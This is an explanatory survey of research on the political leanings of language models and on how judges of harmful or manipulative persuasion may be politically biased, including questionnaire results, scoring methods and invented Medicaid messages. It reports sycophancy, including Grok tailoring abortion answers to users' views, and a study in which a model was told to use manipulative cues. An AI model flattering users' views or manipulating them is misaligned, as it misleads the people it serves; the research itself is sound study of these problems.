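# Political leanings of language models and political bias in judgments of harmful persuasion

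## What do "left-leaning model" and "harmful persuasion" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, having learned from an enormous amount of writing which pieces tend to follow which. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them about political topics such as tax and abortion, and researchers have given the models questionnaires like those written for voters. In many of these studies, the models' answers fall to the left of the general public's. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a political leaning in the model or mostly reflects how the questions were asked.

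A second dispute concerns persuasion. Models can change people's political opinions in conversation, and developers and governments want to know when this does harm. Paid readers or other language models often decide which messages count as harmful or manipulative, and either may favor one side of a contested subject.

### Two scales and a moving centre

"Left" and "right" can refer to positions on at least two scales. The economic scale runs from redistribution, public services and regulation on the left to low taxes and free markets on the right. The social scale covers matters such as sexual morality, crime and immigration, and runs from libertarian to authoritarian or, in other versions, from progressive to traditional. The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that dates from 2000, gives each respondent a score on each scale. Western politicians tend to combine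 left-wing economic views with progressive social views, and right-wing economic views with traditional ones, but voters often don't. In much of the world, especially in poorer and formerly communist countries, people with traditional views on family and sex are more likely to want left-wing economic policy. A claim that a model "leans left" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the scale.

A definition of "left-leaning" also has to specify the country. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,357 US adults, reported by Daniller (2025) in *Most Americans say government has a responsibility to ensure health care coverage*, 66% said the federal government has that responsibility, but only 35% wanted a single national insurance programme. In Britain, Taylor and Dayan, in *Public satisfaction with the NHS and social care in 2025 (BSA)*, found that 89% of adults thought the National Health Service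 should be free when people need it, and 81% thought it should be funded mainly through taxes. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different wording. Still, a model's endorsement of a tax-funded national health system would match the view of a minority in the US and a large majority in Britain.

Whether a model counts as left-leaning also depends on the comparison group. In Daniller's figures, 90% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said the government should ensure health coverage. Among Republicans, the share ranged from 60% of those with lower incomes to 28% of those with upper incomes. A model that agrees with the statement is therefore to the left of most Republicans but agrees with most Americans. Republican opinion also changes over time, and only 32% of Republicans held that view in 2021.

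Experts on different continents seem to mean roughly the same thing by "economic left", even though voters' positions, and so the political centre, differ between countries. *A global scale of economic left-right party positions* (2025) compares how experts in Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States place political parties. Correcting for differences in how the experts read the scale barely changed the scores (the correlation between raw and corrected placements was 0.992), though individual parties shifted more in comparisons between regions. A left lean is therefore a score or pattern of answers closer to left-of-centre people or parties than to right-of-centre ones, on a stated scale and in a stated country.

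Being at the political centre is also different from being neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that any system takes some kind of position on a political topic, even by doing nothing, and that developers can only approximate neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines neutrality without a left–right axis. An answer is neutral when approval from opposing groups is balanced and as high as possible. With 7,434 participants and 20 issues, Stray found that answers could win high approval from both sides even where the sides disagreed strongly. This standard suits answers meant to inform, but approval from both sides is a poor test of whether a persuasive message is fair, because such a message is meant to take a side.

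### How a model comes to have an answer

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next fragment of text. When asked whether the rich should pay more tax, this model may continue with an argument or with more survey questions, because both appear in its training text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and then on ratings of its answers. The result is called a tuned model, and it is the kind most of the public uses.

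The ratings come from annotators, people who label texts or rate answers under written instructions, and in some cases from other models. Typically an annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A model produces too many answers in training for people to rate them all, so developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher.

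Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answers that sound warmer about trade unions. The reward model will learn to score such answers about 0.4 points higher, and developers will then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. The score doesn't show why the 60 preferred those answers, and they could have been choosing better grammar.

A model judge is a language model that labels or scores texts, as a human annotator would. It receives each text with instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. Researchers usually check a model judge by comparing its labels with human ones. High agreement doesn't show that the judge is unbiased, because a judge that matches human annotators will also reproduce any slant they share.

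A test can give a precise score without measuring what it is meant to measure. The degree to which it does measure this is called construct validity. When a voter agrees that the state should own the railways, there is some reason to think she will still agree next week and may vote accordingly. A model's answer may change with the wording of the question, or with hints about who is asking. Researchers call the second tendency sycophancy, meaning that the model fits its answers to the views the person seems to hold. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists sycophancy among the features that can make a model persuasive, because agreement helps to build trust. A sycophantic model is hard to place on any scale, since its score partly reflects the views of the person asking.

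### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about her body in the same session.

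Process harm is the wrong of influencing someone by bypassing their judgement. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Either can occur without the other. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, honest advice about diet can lead to an eating disorder. A manipulative message can also fail to influence its reader.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had two versions of a model argue with members of the public about policy. They instructed one version to use manipulative cues, meaning listed features of a message such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave the other only the goal. Cues appeared in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' minds.

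Outcome harm is hard to apply to politics. Akbulut and colleagues tie it to whether the change goes against the person's self-interest, which works for a bad investment. Suppose instead that a chatbot persuades a man to oppose a higher minimum wage. That harms him if the increase would have raised his pay, but helps him if it would have led to him losing his job. He may also have been thinking about what is fair to other people, in which case his self-interest is the wrong measure. People have argued about minimum wages for decades, and anyone deciding whether the conversation was harmful has to settle that argument or implicitly assume an answer. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this judgment by using change in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm, though they acknowledge that this measure also captures honest persuasion.

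El-Sayed and colleagues chose to focus on process harm partly because its wrongness is less open to dispute. People on the left and right agree that manipulation is wrong, but they can still disagree about which messages are manipulative.

An appeal to emotion does not by itself make persuasion harmful. Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, defend a French advertisement from 2020 in which a family ignores distancing rules to celebrate an elderly woman's birthday, and days later she is in hospital. The music and pictures stir the viewer's feelings, but they also direct attention to a risk the viewer can weigh. Godber and Origgi consider an emotional appeal legitimate when it accompanies reasons and does not undermine the audience's interest in acquiring true beliefs. Applying that last condition requires a view of what is true, so a judge who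 thought the risk exaggerated would call the same advertisement scaremongering.

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall is suspicious of reason-giving as well. He argues that people keep many of their political beliefs for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, and that a persuader who covertly works on those reasons is manipulating them even while offering arguments. Marshall presents this as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh, and it depends on psychological assumptions that he treats with some caution. Even if it is only partly right, much ordinary campaigning could be labeled "manipulative", and a judge has wide discretion over which cases to mark.

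### Two messages about Medicaid

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. A 2025 law requires most states to start checking in January 2027 that many adult recipients work, study or volunteer, although states may wait until July 1 to deny benefits. According to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), supporters want to keep benefits from people who do not deserve them and to cut $300 billion over a decade. Critics fear that people who should have coverage will lose it because they cannot manage the paperwork.

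Here are two invented messages about a work rule. The first reads, "Maria works nights. A clerk lost her form, and her insulin stops on Friday. The people behind this don't care. Scrap the work rule." The second reads, "Danny can't walk. He has waited seven months for a carer while money goes to people who could work and won't. They don't care. Keep the work rule." Each has a suffering person, a group to blame and a demand. They are a mirrored pair, meaning two messages that are alike in form and technique but support opposite political sides. Political leanings could still lead a judge to treat the two messages differently at four points.

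The choice of topics can bias a study before anyone reads a message. Akbulut and colleagues had the model argue for or against three policies with their American participants: Medicaid work mandates, live facial recognition by police and an end to federal money for public broadcasters. If a team collected only messages like Danny's because it found those worrying, its sample would guarantee the finding that every harmful message comes from the right. A team preoccupied with scare stories about benefit cuts would get the opposite result just as easily.

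Someone must then define the harm. Akbulut and colleagues also wrote arguments on cards for participants who did not talk to the model, and these suggest several possible harms. The arguments against the Medicaid rule include millions of people losing insurance and parents being punished for unpaid caring. Those in favour include strained state budgets and encouraging people to gain skills. Danny's message is the dangerous one if the harm is lost coverage, but Maria's is if the harm is wasted public money or years out of work.

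An annotator's labels depend on what they believe to be true. Most working-age adults on Medicaid have jobs, but in KFF's *Poll* (2025), a survey of 1,322 US adults by a health-policy research organisation, only 37% knew this, and 77% of Republicans did not. An annotator who knows it may mark Danny's message as misleading, while one who doesn't may read it as a plain description of a queue. An annotator who believes that people rarely lose their insurance over lost forms may mark Maria's as misleading. Labels could then split along party lines even though some annotators had the facts right. A gap between the labels on the two sides' messages doesn't prove bias on its own, since one side's messages may be more accurate. Facts are less help in judging blame. "They don't care" attacks a group's motives in both messages, and no statistic explains why it should count as maligning in one and fair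 comment in the other.

Even with the labels fixed, the analyst has choices. KFF found that 62% of adults initially favoured Medicaid work requirements. Support fell to 32% when people heard that most enrollees already work and that many could lose coverage over paperwork. It rose to 77% when they heard that the rule could reserve Medicaid for the elderly, people with disabilities and low-income children. The opponents' argument moved support by 30 percentage points and the supporters' by 15, so the opponents' argument looks twice as powerful.

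But the supporters had fewer people left to win over. If everyone who moved went the same way, the opponents' argument converted 30 of an available 62 points, or 48%, and the supporters' argument converted 15 of 38, or 39%. Both ways of comparing the arguments are correct, so an analyst who already suspects one side can report whichever fits that suspicion. The make-up of the sample also matters, because the share of people left to persuade differs by party. Initial support in the poll was 82% among Republicans, 60% among independents and 47% among Democrats, according to News From The States.

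Labels connect the dispute about models' politics to the dispute about persuasion. Annotators who rate answers for a reward model do similar work to annotators who label persuasion, and models tuned with those ratings can then do the persuasion labeling. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used a model to judge every model response in their public-policy conversations. A model that leans left on a questionnaire might also rate Danny's message as more manipulative than Maria's, but it might not, because answering a political question and spotting an appeal to fear are different tasks. A critic who says the labels are biased therefore has to show the lean in the labels themselves.

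## What do political tests show when language models take them?

Most of the evidence that models lean left comes from political-orientation tests, which are fixed sets of questions that place a respondent on one or more political scales. Journalists, pollsters and civic educators wrote these tests for people. Researchers give the questions to a model, usually one at a time, and score its answers as they would a voter's. Scores mean different things on different tests, because some tests compare the respondent with parties or the public and others make no comparison.

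### How the tests turn answers into scores

The Political Compass Test offers four answers to each statement, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. It gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic scale and libertarian on the social one. In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT the test. It disagreed that the rich pay too much tax, a left-wing answer, and agreed that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime, a libertarian one. The test's designers chose where zero lies on each scale, and it need not be where the average voter stands, so an economic score of −4 doesn't show how many people are further left.

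Models sometimes refuse to choose an answer, and researchers then have to decide how to score the question. Maxim Lott, whose website Tracking AI gives chatbots the test every day, repeats the question up to ten times. If the chatbot still refuses, he scores its most recent answer to that question and marks the refusal, so a chatbot that has stopped answering can keep its old position on the chart.

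The Pew Research Center's Political Typology sorts US adults into nine groups by their survey answers, from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to the "Progressive Left", and its quiz assigns each person to the group they most resemble. *Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Kurtulus and Kruspe, 2025) summarises Choudhary's comparison of four chatbots. ChatGPT-4 was classed as an "Establishment Liberal", like 13% of the public, and Perplexity as "Outsider Left", like 10%, while Claude and Gemini gave more centrist answers. Because a group label doesn't show how closely a respondent fits the group, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) instead averages the answers to 25 typology questions on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

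In several European countries, voters can use questionnaires that compare their views with those of political parties. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes one, the Wahl-O-Mat, before each major election. The 2025 edition has 38 statements, on subjects such as military aid to Ukraine and a minimum wage of 15 euros, and the parties give their official answers in advance. A voter answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and can give some statements double weight. A party gets two points when its answer matches the voter's, one point when only one of the two answers is neutral, and nothing when they take opposite sides. The maximum without double weights is 76 points, so a party with 55 points scores 72.4%.

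Someone who picked answers at random would score 50% on average with a party that never answered "neutral", so a score near 50% doesn't indicate sympathy with a party. A score well below 50% means that the respondent disagrees with the party more often than they agree.

### Measuring the distance from Democrats and Republicans

Opinion polls allow models' answers to be compared with the public's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they could record the probability of each answer ("A", "B", "C" and so on) rather than only the model's top choice. They set refusals aside and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. They could then compare each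 model's spread of answers with the spread among a group such as Democrats.

Poll options usually run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a sensible distance has to respect that order. Santurkar and colleagues' measure starts by turning each spread into running totals, from the first option to the last. It then sums the absolute differences between the two sets of totals and divides by the number of options minus one:

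d = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F_N − G_N|) / (N − 1)

F and G are the running totals, and N is the number of options. The distance is 0 when the spreads are identical and 1 when everyone in one group picks the first option and everyone in the other picks the last. An invented question with four options shows the arithmetic.

| | Share choosing each option | Running totals | Distance from the model |
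|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 | |
| Democrats | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 1 | (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.117 |
| Republicans | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 = 0.533 |

The model is much closer to the Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues calculate an alignment score by averaging the distances over all questions and subtracting the result from one, so a higher score means the two are more alike.

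A model can always choose the Democrats' most popular answer and still have a low alignment score with Democrats. If the model in the example put all its probability on the first option, its distance from the Democrats would more than double, to 0.25, because half of them chose something else. Santurkar and colleagues saw this in text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model that typically put over 99% of its probability on one option. Its alignment was 0.721 with liberals, 0.683 with conservatives and 0.661 with people who called themselves very conservative. The older base model davinci matched all these groups more closely, scoring between 0.768 and 0.792 with every ideological group. Text-davinci-003 was more like liberals than conservatives overall, but it matched conservatives best on some topics, including religion.

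### Early results, 2023 and 2024

Hartmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. They used 130 statements from the German Wahl-O-Mat, the Dutch StemWijzer and the Political Compass Test, and repeated 100 of them under five changed conditions, including reversed order, negated wording and translation. On the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2021 election, ChatGPT agreed most with the Greens (72.4%) and least with the right-wing AfD (38.2%). The Greens came first or tied for first under every condition. On the StemWijzer, ChatGPT agreed most with the Dutch green party GroenLinks (47%). In the 2021 elections, the German Greens won 14.8% of the vote and GroenLinks won 5.2%.

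Hartmann and colleagues also converted the German scores into hypothetical vote shares by dividing each party's score by the sum for all six parties. On this calculation, ChatGPT favored the socialist Left Party by 13.7 percentage points more than German voters did. This comparison is weak, and the agreement scores themselves are better evidence, because the scores are close together. The Greens' 72.4% becomes a vote share of about 21%, and the AfD's 38.2% becomes about 11%, roughly what the AfD won. A chatbot that disagrees with a party on most questions would be unlikely to give it its usual share of the vote.

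In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave each of 11 tests to each of 24 tuned models ten times between December 2023 and January 2024, for a total of 2,640 sittings. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social scale. Most models also scored left of centre on nearly all the other tests. The exception was the Nolan Test, where most were classed as centrist, and Rozado could not explain why. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, the models were clearly left-wing but not significantly libertarian. Scores were similar when models retook a test, with a median variation of about 8%.

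Rozado repeated a question up to ten times when a model gave no valid answer. This happened about a third of the time with GPT-4, often because it replied that it had no political preferences. He also tested five base models, which scored near the centre on most tests. However, their replies were often incoherent, and answers picked at random also score near the centre. A centrist score can come from moderate answers, from strong answers on both sides that cancel out, or from answers that don't follow the questions.

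### Party questionnaires in Germany, Switzerland and Denmark

Two teams used the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 election. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, gave its statements five times to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek R1. V3 answered only after they told it to play a voter, and GPT-4o sometimes needed an instruction to behave like a human. Kurtulus and Kruspe asked gpt-3.5-turbo, deepseek-chat and grok-3-mini each question 100 times. Their stricter score counts only identical answers, so a neutral reply gets no points for agreement with a party that takes a side. Random answers would score 33%.

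| Agreement with party (%) | ChatGPT, 2021 questionnaire (Hartmann and colleagues) | Average of three models, 2025 questionnaire (Dormuth and colleagues) | gpt-3.5-turbo in German, 2025 questionnaire, identical answers only (Kurtulus and Kruspe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 67 | 76 | 66 |
| Greens | 72 | 79 | 84 |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 64 | 77 | 76 |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 55 | 45 | 45 |
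| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 55 | 47 | 45 |
| AfD | 38 | 28 | 26 |

The statements and scoring differ, so small differences between columns mean little. But in all three columns, the Greens come first, the AfD comes last, and every left-of-centre party scores higher than every right-of-centre one. The AfD's scores are below what random answers would produce. The models don't simply agree more the further left a party is, since the Left Party never comes first.

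When Kurtulus and Kruspe asked in English, gpt-3.5-turbo's agreement fell from 84% to 58% with the Greens and from 26% to 11% with the AfD. It also fell with every other party, so the change of language lowered the model's overall agreement more than it changed which side the model favoured. Kurtulus and Kruspe add that views Americans would call centre-left are closer to the mainstream in Germany. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and Rettenberger, 2025), which also used the Wahl-O-Mat, found that larger models leaned further left.

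*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares language models with 184 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament, using their answers to the questionnaire Smartvote. Barmettler gave it to 72 models and kept the 66 that answered enough of it. Smartvote asks about proposals such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Its four possible answers, from "yes" to "no", count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. The agreement score is based on the square of the gap between two answers, so large disagreements lower it disproportionately. "Yes" against "rather yes" scores 94 out of 100, and "yes" against "no" scores 0.

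Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. More than half of the models departed somewhat from this left-to-right order, most often because they agreed most with the centrist Green Liberals. When Barmettler placed the models on a two-dimensional map of the politicians' answers, they clustered nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. The map captures only two-thirds of the variation among the politicians, which may explain why the closest parties differ between the two methods. Either way, the models were to the left of parliament's average. They were significantly to the left in nine of 13 policy areas, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and media.

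Leading models from different families also agreed with each other more than two politicians from the same party did, at 92.3% on average compared with 88.6%. Chinese and Western models scored in a similar political range. Barmettler excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused to answer 83.6% of the questions.

In February and March 2026, a Danish team led by Stephanie Brandl had models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families take candidate tests from the 2022 and 2026 elections. Voters use these tests to compare their views with those of parliamentary candidates. The team placed the models' answers on an economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. According to *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026), all the models landed at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats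 and The Alternative, a green party.

### Advice to voters follows a different pattern

Brandl's team then had chatbots recommend parties to invented voters, whose opinions came from real candidates' answers. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, all of which are right of centre. This put the right at some disadvantage, although Liberal Alliance is also on the right.

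In Germany, Gemini's voting recommendations even tilted towards the AfD. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 election on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to them. They compared its choices with those of a standard formula, which multiplies the gap between a voter and a party on each issue by the issue's importance to the voter, adds up the results and picks the party with the smallest total. Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. But it named the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever named the Left Party or BSW, which split from the Left Party.

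Advising a voter is a different task from answering a political questionnaire. The chatbot is given the voter's opinions and has to match them to the parties' positions, so mistakes about those positions can tilt its advice even if it favors none of the parties. Atkinson and Saproza could not trace the cause of the tilt, but their result means that one cannot infer from a model's left-leaning questionnaire answers that it will send voters to left-wing parties.

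### How large is the lean?

On the Political Compass Test, the models Rozado tested scored, on average, about two-fifths of the way from the centre to the left and libertarian ends. On the Wahl-O-Mat, the three models Dormuth and colleagues tested scored 32 percentage points higher for agreement with the Greens than with the Christian Democrats. If all 38 statements count equally, that is equivalent to agreeing with the Greens on 12 more statements than with the Christian Democrats. The gap is substantial, though the models' preference among the left-of-centre parties is much weaker.

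The lean appears smaller when measured with poll questions. Text-davinci-003's alignment with liberals and its alignment with conservatives differed by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average includes many questions on which Americans of all parties answer alike, so it hides larger gaps on other questions. The six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of 1,540 poll questions, and on 75–82% of the questions that divided the parties most. People can therefore make the lean look small or large by choosing whether to quote the average over all questions or the result for the most divisive ones.

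### Newer models, and the case of Grok

Papers from 2026 report the same pattern. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass. An unmodified GPT model in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) and most of the larger tuned models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) fell there too. The latter study shuffled the answer options, so a model that always picks the first option would score near zero. A score close to the centre may therefore mean only that a model's answers did not depend on the statements.

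The lean may be shrinking in some models. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 across 4,000 answers and found the newer versions less left-leaning. But Barmettler found no trend in 12 comparisons of older and newer models, where six moved in each direction. With so few pairs, he could easily have missed a modest trend.

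*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (November 2026) places eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on the political compass. It uses open-ended answers rather than a questionnaire, and measures which arguments a model mentions, which it puts first and which it develops at length. All eight models fell in the libertarian-left quadrant on all three measures. None of these studies covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so these tests have not yet measured the lean of the leading models at the end of 2026.

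Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the most frequent exception. It was the closest to neutral in the November study. There, 52.3% of its answers opened with a left-wing economic argument, compared with 59–61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test scored from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), seven of the eight models scored between +19 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was not significantly different from zero.

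The strongest right-wing result comes from *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher, 2026), which reports that SuperGrok rated the AfD as the most effective future government on almost half of the economic and social indicators it was asked about, relying mostly on the AfD's own material. The economist Marcel Fratzscher suspects deliberate distortion, but a system that draws on a party's own publications could produce the same rating without anyone intending it.

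Other tests put Grok on the left, like the other models. In Kurtulus and Kruspe's study, grok-3-mini agreed with the Greens on 66% of statements and with the AfD on 11%, although xAI's leaders had said they wanted a less "woke" model. Grok was also among the models that clustered left of centre on Smartvote. Some of the disagreement between tests may come from differences between Grok versions. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 in conversations about abortion and found that the newer version had stopped adapting its answers to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones.

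## Do the tests measure the model or the way it is asked?

Grok's answers about abortion depended on the politics of the person asking. If other models behave the same way, their test scores partly depend on the tester's politics. Scores may also depend on the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, and whether the model has to pick one. If these effects were large enough and moved scores to the left, the left lean could come from the testing rather than the model.

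### Forcing a model to choose

The Political Compass Test offers four answers, none of them neutral, so a model that declines to take sides cannot complete it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 papers that had given the test to language models and found that 10 used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues argue that an answer a model gives only when pushed is a poor guide to its politics.

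Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the statements and the answer options without telling them to choose one. The two versions of GPT-4 never picked an option, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 did so once between them. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option 76% of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that the test could not score. Of these, 63 argued both sides of the statement, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals.

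Pressing the models harder to choose an answer had inconsistent effects. GPT-4 gave almost no usable answers even under the most extreme prompt, which claimed that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose, but mostly stopped complying once the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

Röttger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B respond to the statements in free text, for example as a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. On the economic scale, about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's were towards the right. On the social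 scale, 85% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69% of Mistral's were towards the libertarian end.

These percentages rest on few statements. For GPT-3.5, 4 of 6 economic changes were to the right and 11 of 13 social changes were in the libertarian direction. For Mistral, the counts were 7 of 10 and 9 of 13. The social shift may also have little to do with politics. Törnberg and Schimmel coded every statement on the test and found that agreement is the authoritarian answer on 25 of the 35 social statements with a political direction. A model that disagrees more often in free text will therefore look more libertarian. Switching to disagreement on a randomly chosen one of these statements would move it in that direction 71% of the time, which is close to what Röttger and colleagues observed. The economic statements are almost evenly balanced, so disagreeing more often wouldn't explain the rightward changes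 there, but so few statements are weak evidence of a general shift.

Newer evidence points the other way. In one part of *Navigating the digital spectrum*, models wrote an answer in English and then picked the option that matched it. Their scores were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than when they picked an option directly, although differences of that size could be chance. The gaps were larger, at 1.9 and 1.5 points, when the Qwen models reasoned before answering. Only 12 test set-ups per model matched exactly between the two methods, so these figures are rough. The November 2026 study of models' arguments also got its left-libertarian results from open-ended answers.

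Forcing a choice therefore changes the score, but doesn't reliably move it to the left. The objection is stronger against claims about particular models. A forced score for GPT-4 describes which side the model takes when it has to take one, but GPT-4 usually didn't take a side when it wasn't forced to.

### Changing the words, the language and the format

Small changes in wording can change a model's score substantially. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Mistral's economic score ranged from −3.6 to −6.0. Both models' scores moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. Across ten wordings with the same meaning, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62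 statements. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording.

The questionnaire itself could also be at fault. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Political Compass Test for loaded statements and irrelevant ones, including one about astrology. The team combined the test with political questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey with documented methods, to make 89 statements. They used each statement in its original form, reworded, and changed to express the opposite political view. They also asked for a response in ten ways, which made 30 versions of each statement. Eleven models answered each version three times, producing 88,110 responses, nearly all in free text. A classifier labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the team dropped about a third of the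 data, on which the classifier was least confident.

Their score cancels out any habit of agreeing. For left-wing statements, they subtract the share of responses that disagree from the share that agree, which gives L. They do the same for right-wing statements, which gives R. The score is then

bias = (R − L) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so L is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, R is −0.3 and the score is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything has an L and an R of 1, and scores 0.

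No model clearly fell on the right. The tuned models were further left than their base versions in all three open model families, and changing how the question was asked never put a tuned model on the right. The furthest-left models were only about halfway to the end of each scale. Base models were less consistent. One base version of Llama 2 looked moderately left-wing when asked to give its opinion but strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond", so a study that used only one of those prompts would have missed the reversal.

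GPT-4 scored close to the centre, but this may be because it was reluctant to choose a side. Replies that argue both sides count as neutral and pull the score towards zero. GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left, though less on the World Values Survey than on the Political Compass Test, partly because of how the statements framed issues. It agreed with a compass statement that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. A voter can hold both views, and many Americans seem to, since majorities support Medicaid work requirements and government responsibility for health coverage. So these answers are better evidence that a few statements can misplace a respondent than that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself.

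Scores can change after training that has nothing to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four small open models further on eight collections of text, four political and four neutral, and gathered 2,693 complete test results. Settings that control how randomly a model picks its words made little difference to the scores. The wording of the prompt and the extra training both affected them, but political text was no more likely than neutral text to shift a score. The same pattern appeared on another popular questionnaire, the 8 Values test. Reading mathematical formulae doesn't change a person's politics, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that the tests measure in models what they are meant to measure in people.

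Their comparison is coarse because it counts how many of four training tasks produced a statistically significant shift, however small. In one task, neutral text barely moved the model Gemma's social score and political text clearly moved it, but with a looser cut-off for significance, both shifts would have counted equally. The results show that the scores respond to non-political changes in a model, but not that those changes would erase or reverse a lean in larger models.

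*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied most of these features together. It gave all 62 statements to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under each of 300 sampled combinations of language, instructions, option order, answer labels and other features. The choice among 14 languages often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Slovenian and Persian moved them about as much as French and German did, so the shifts don't simply reflect how much text in each language the models were trained on.

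Option order matters more for a model whose answers depend little on the statements. In the original order, a model that always picked the first option would score about 4.4 points from the centre on the social scale, which would make it look as if it had strong political views. The left-libertarian scores of the larger models, and of the GPT model in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, are averages over different option orders, so option order can't explain them.

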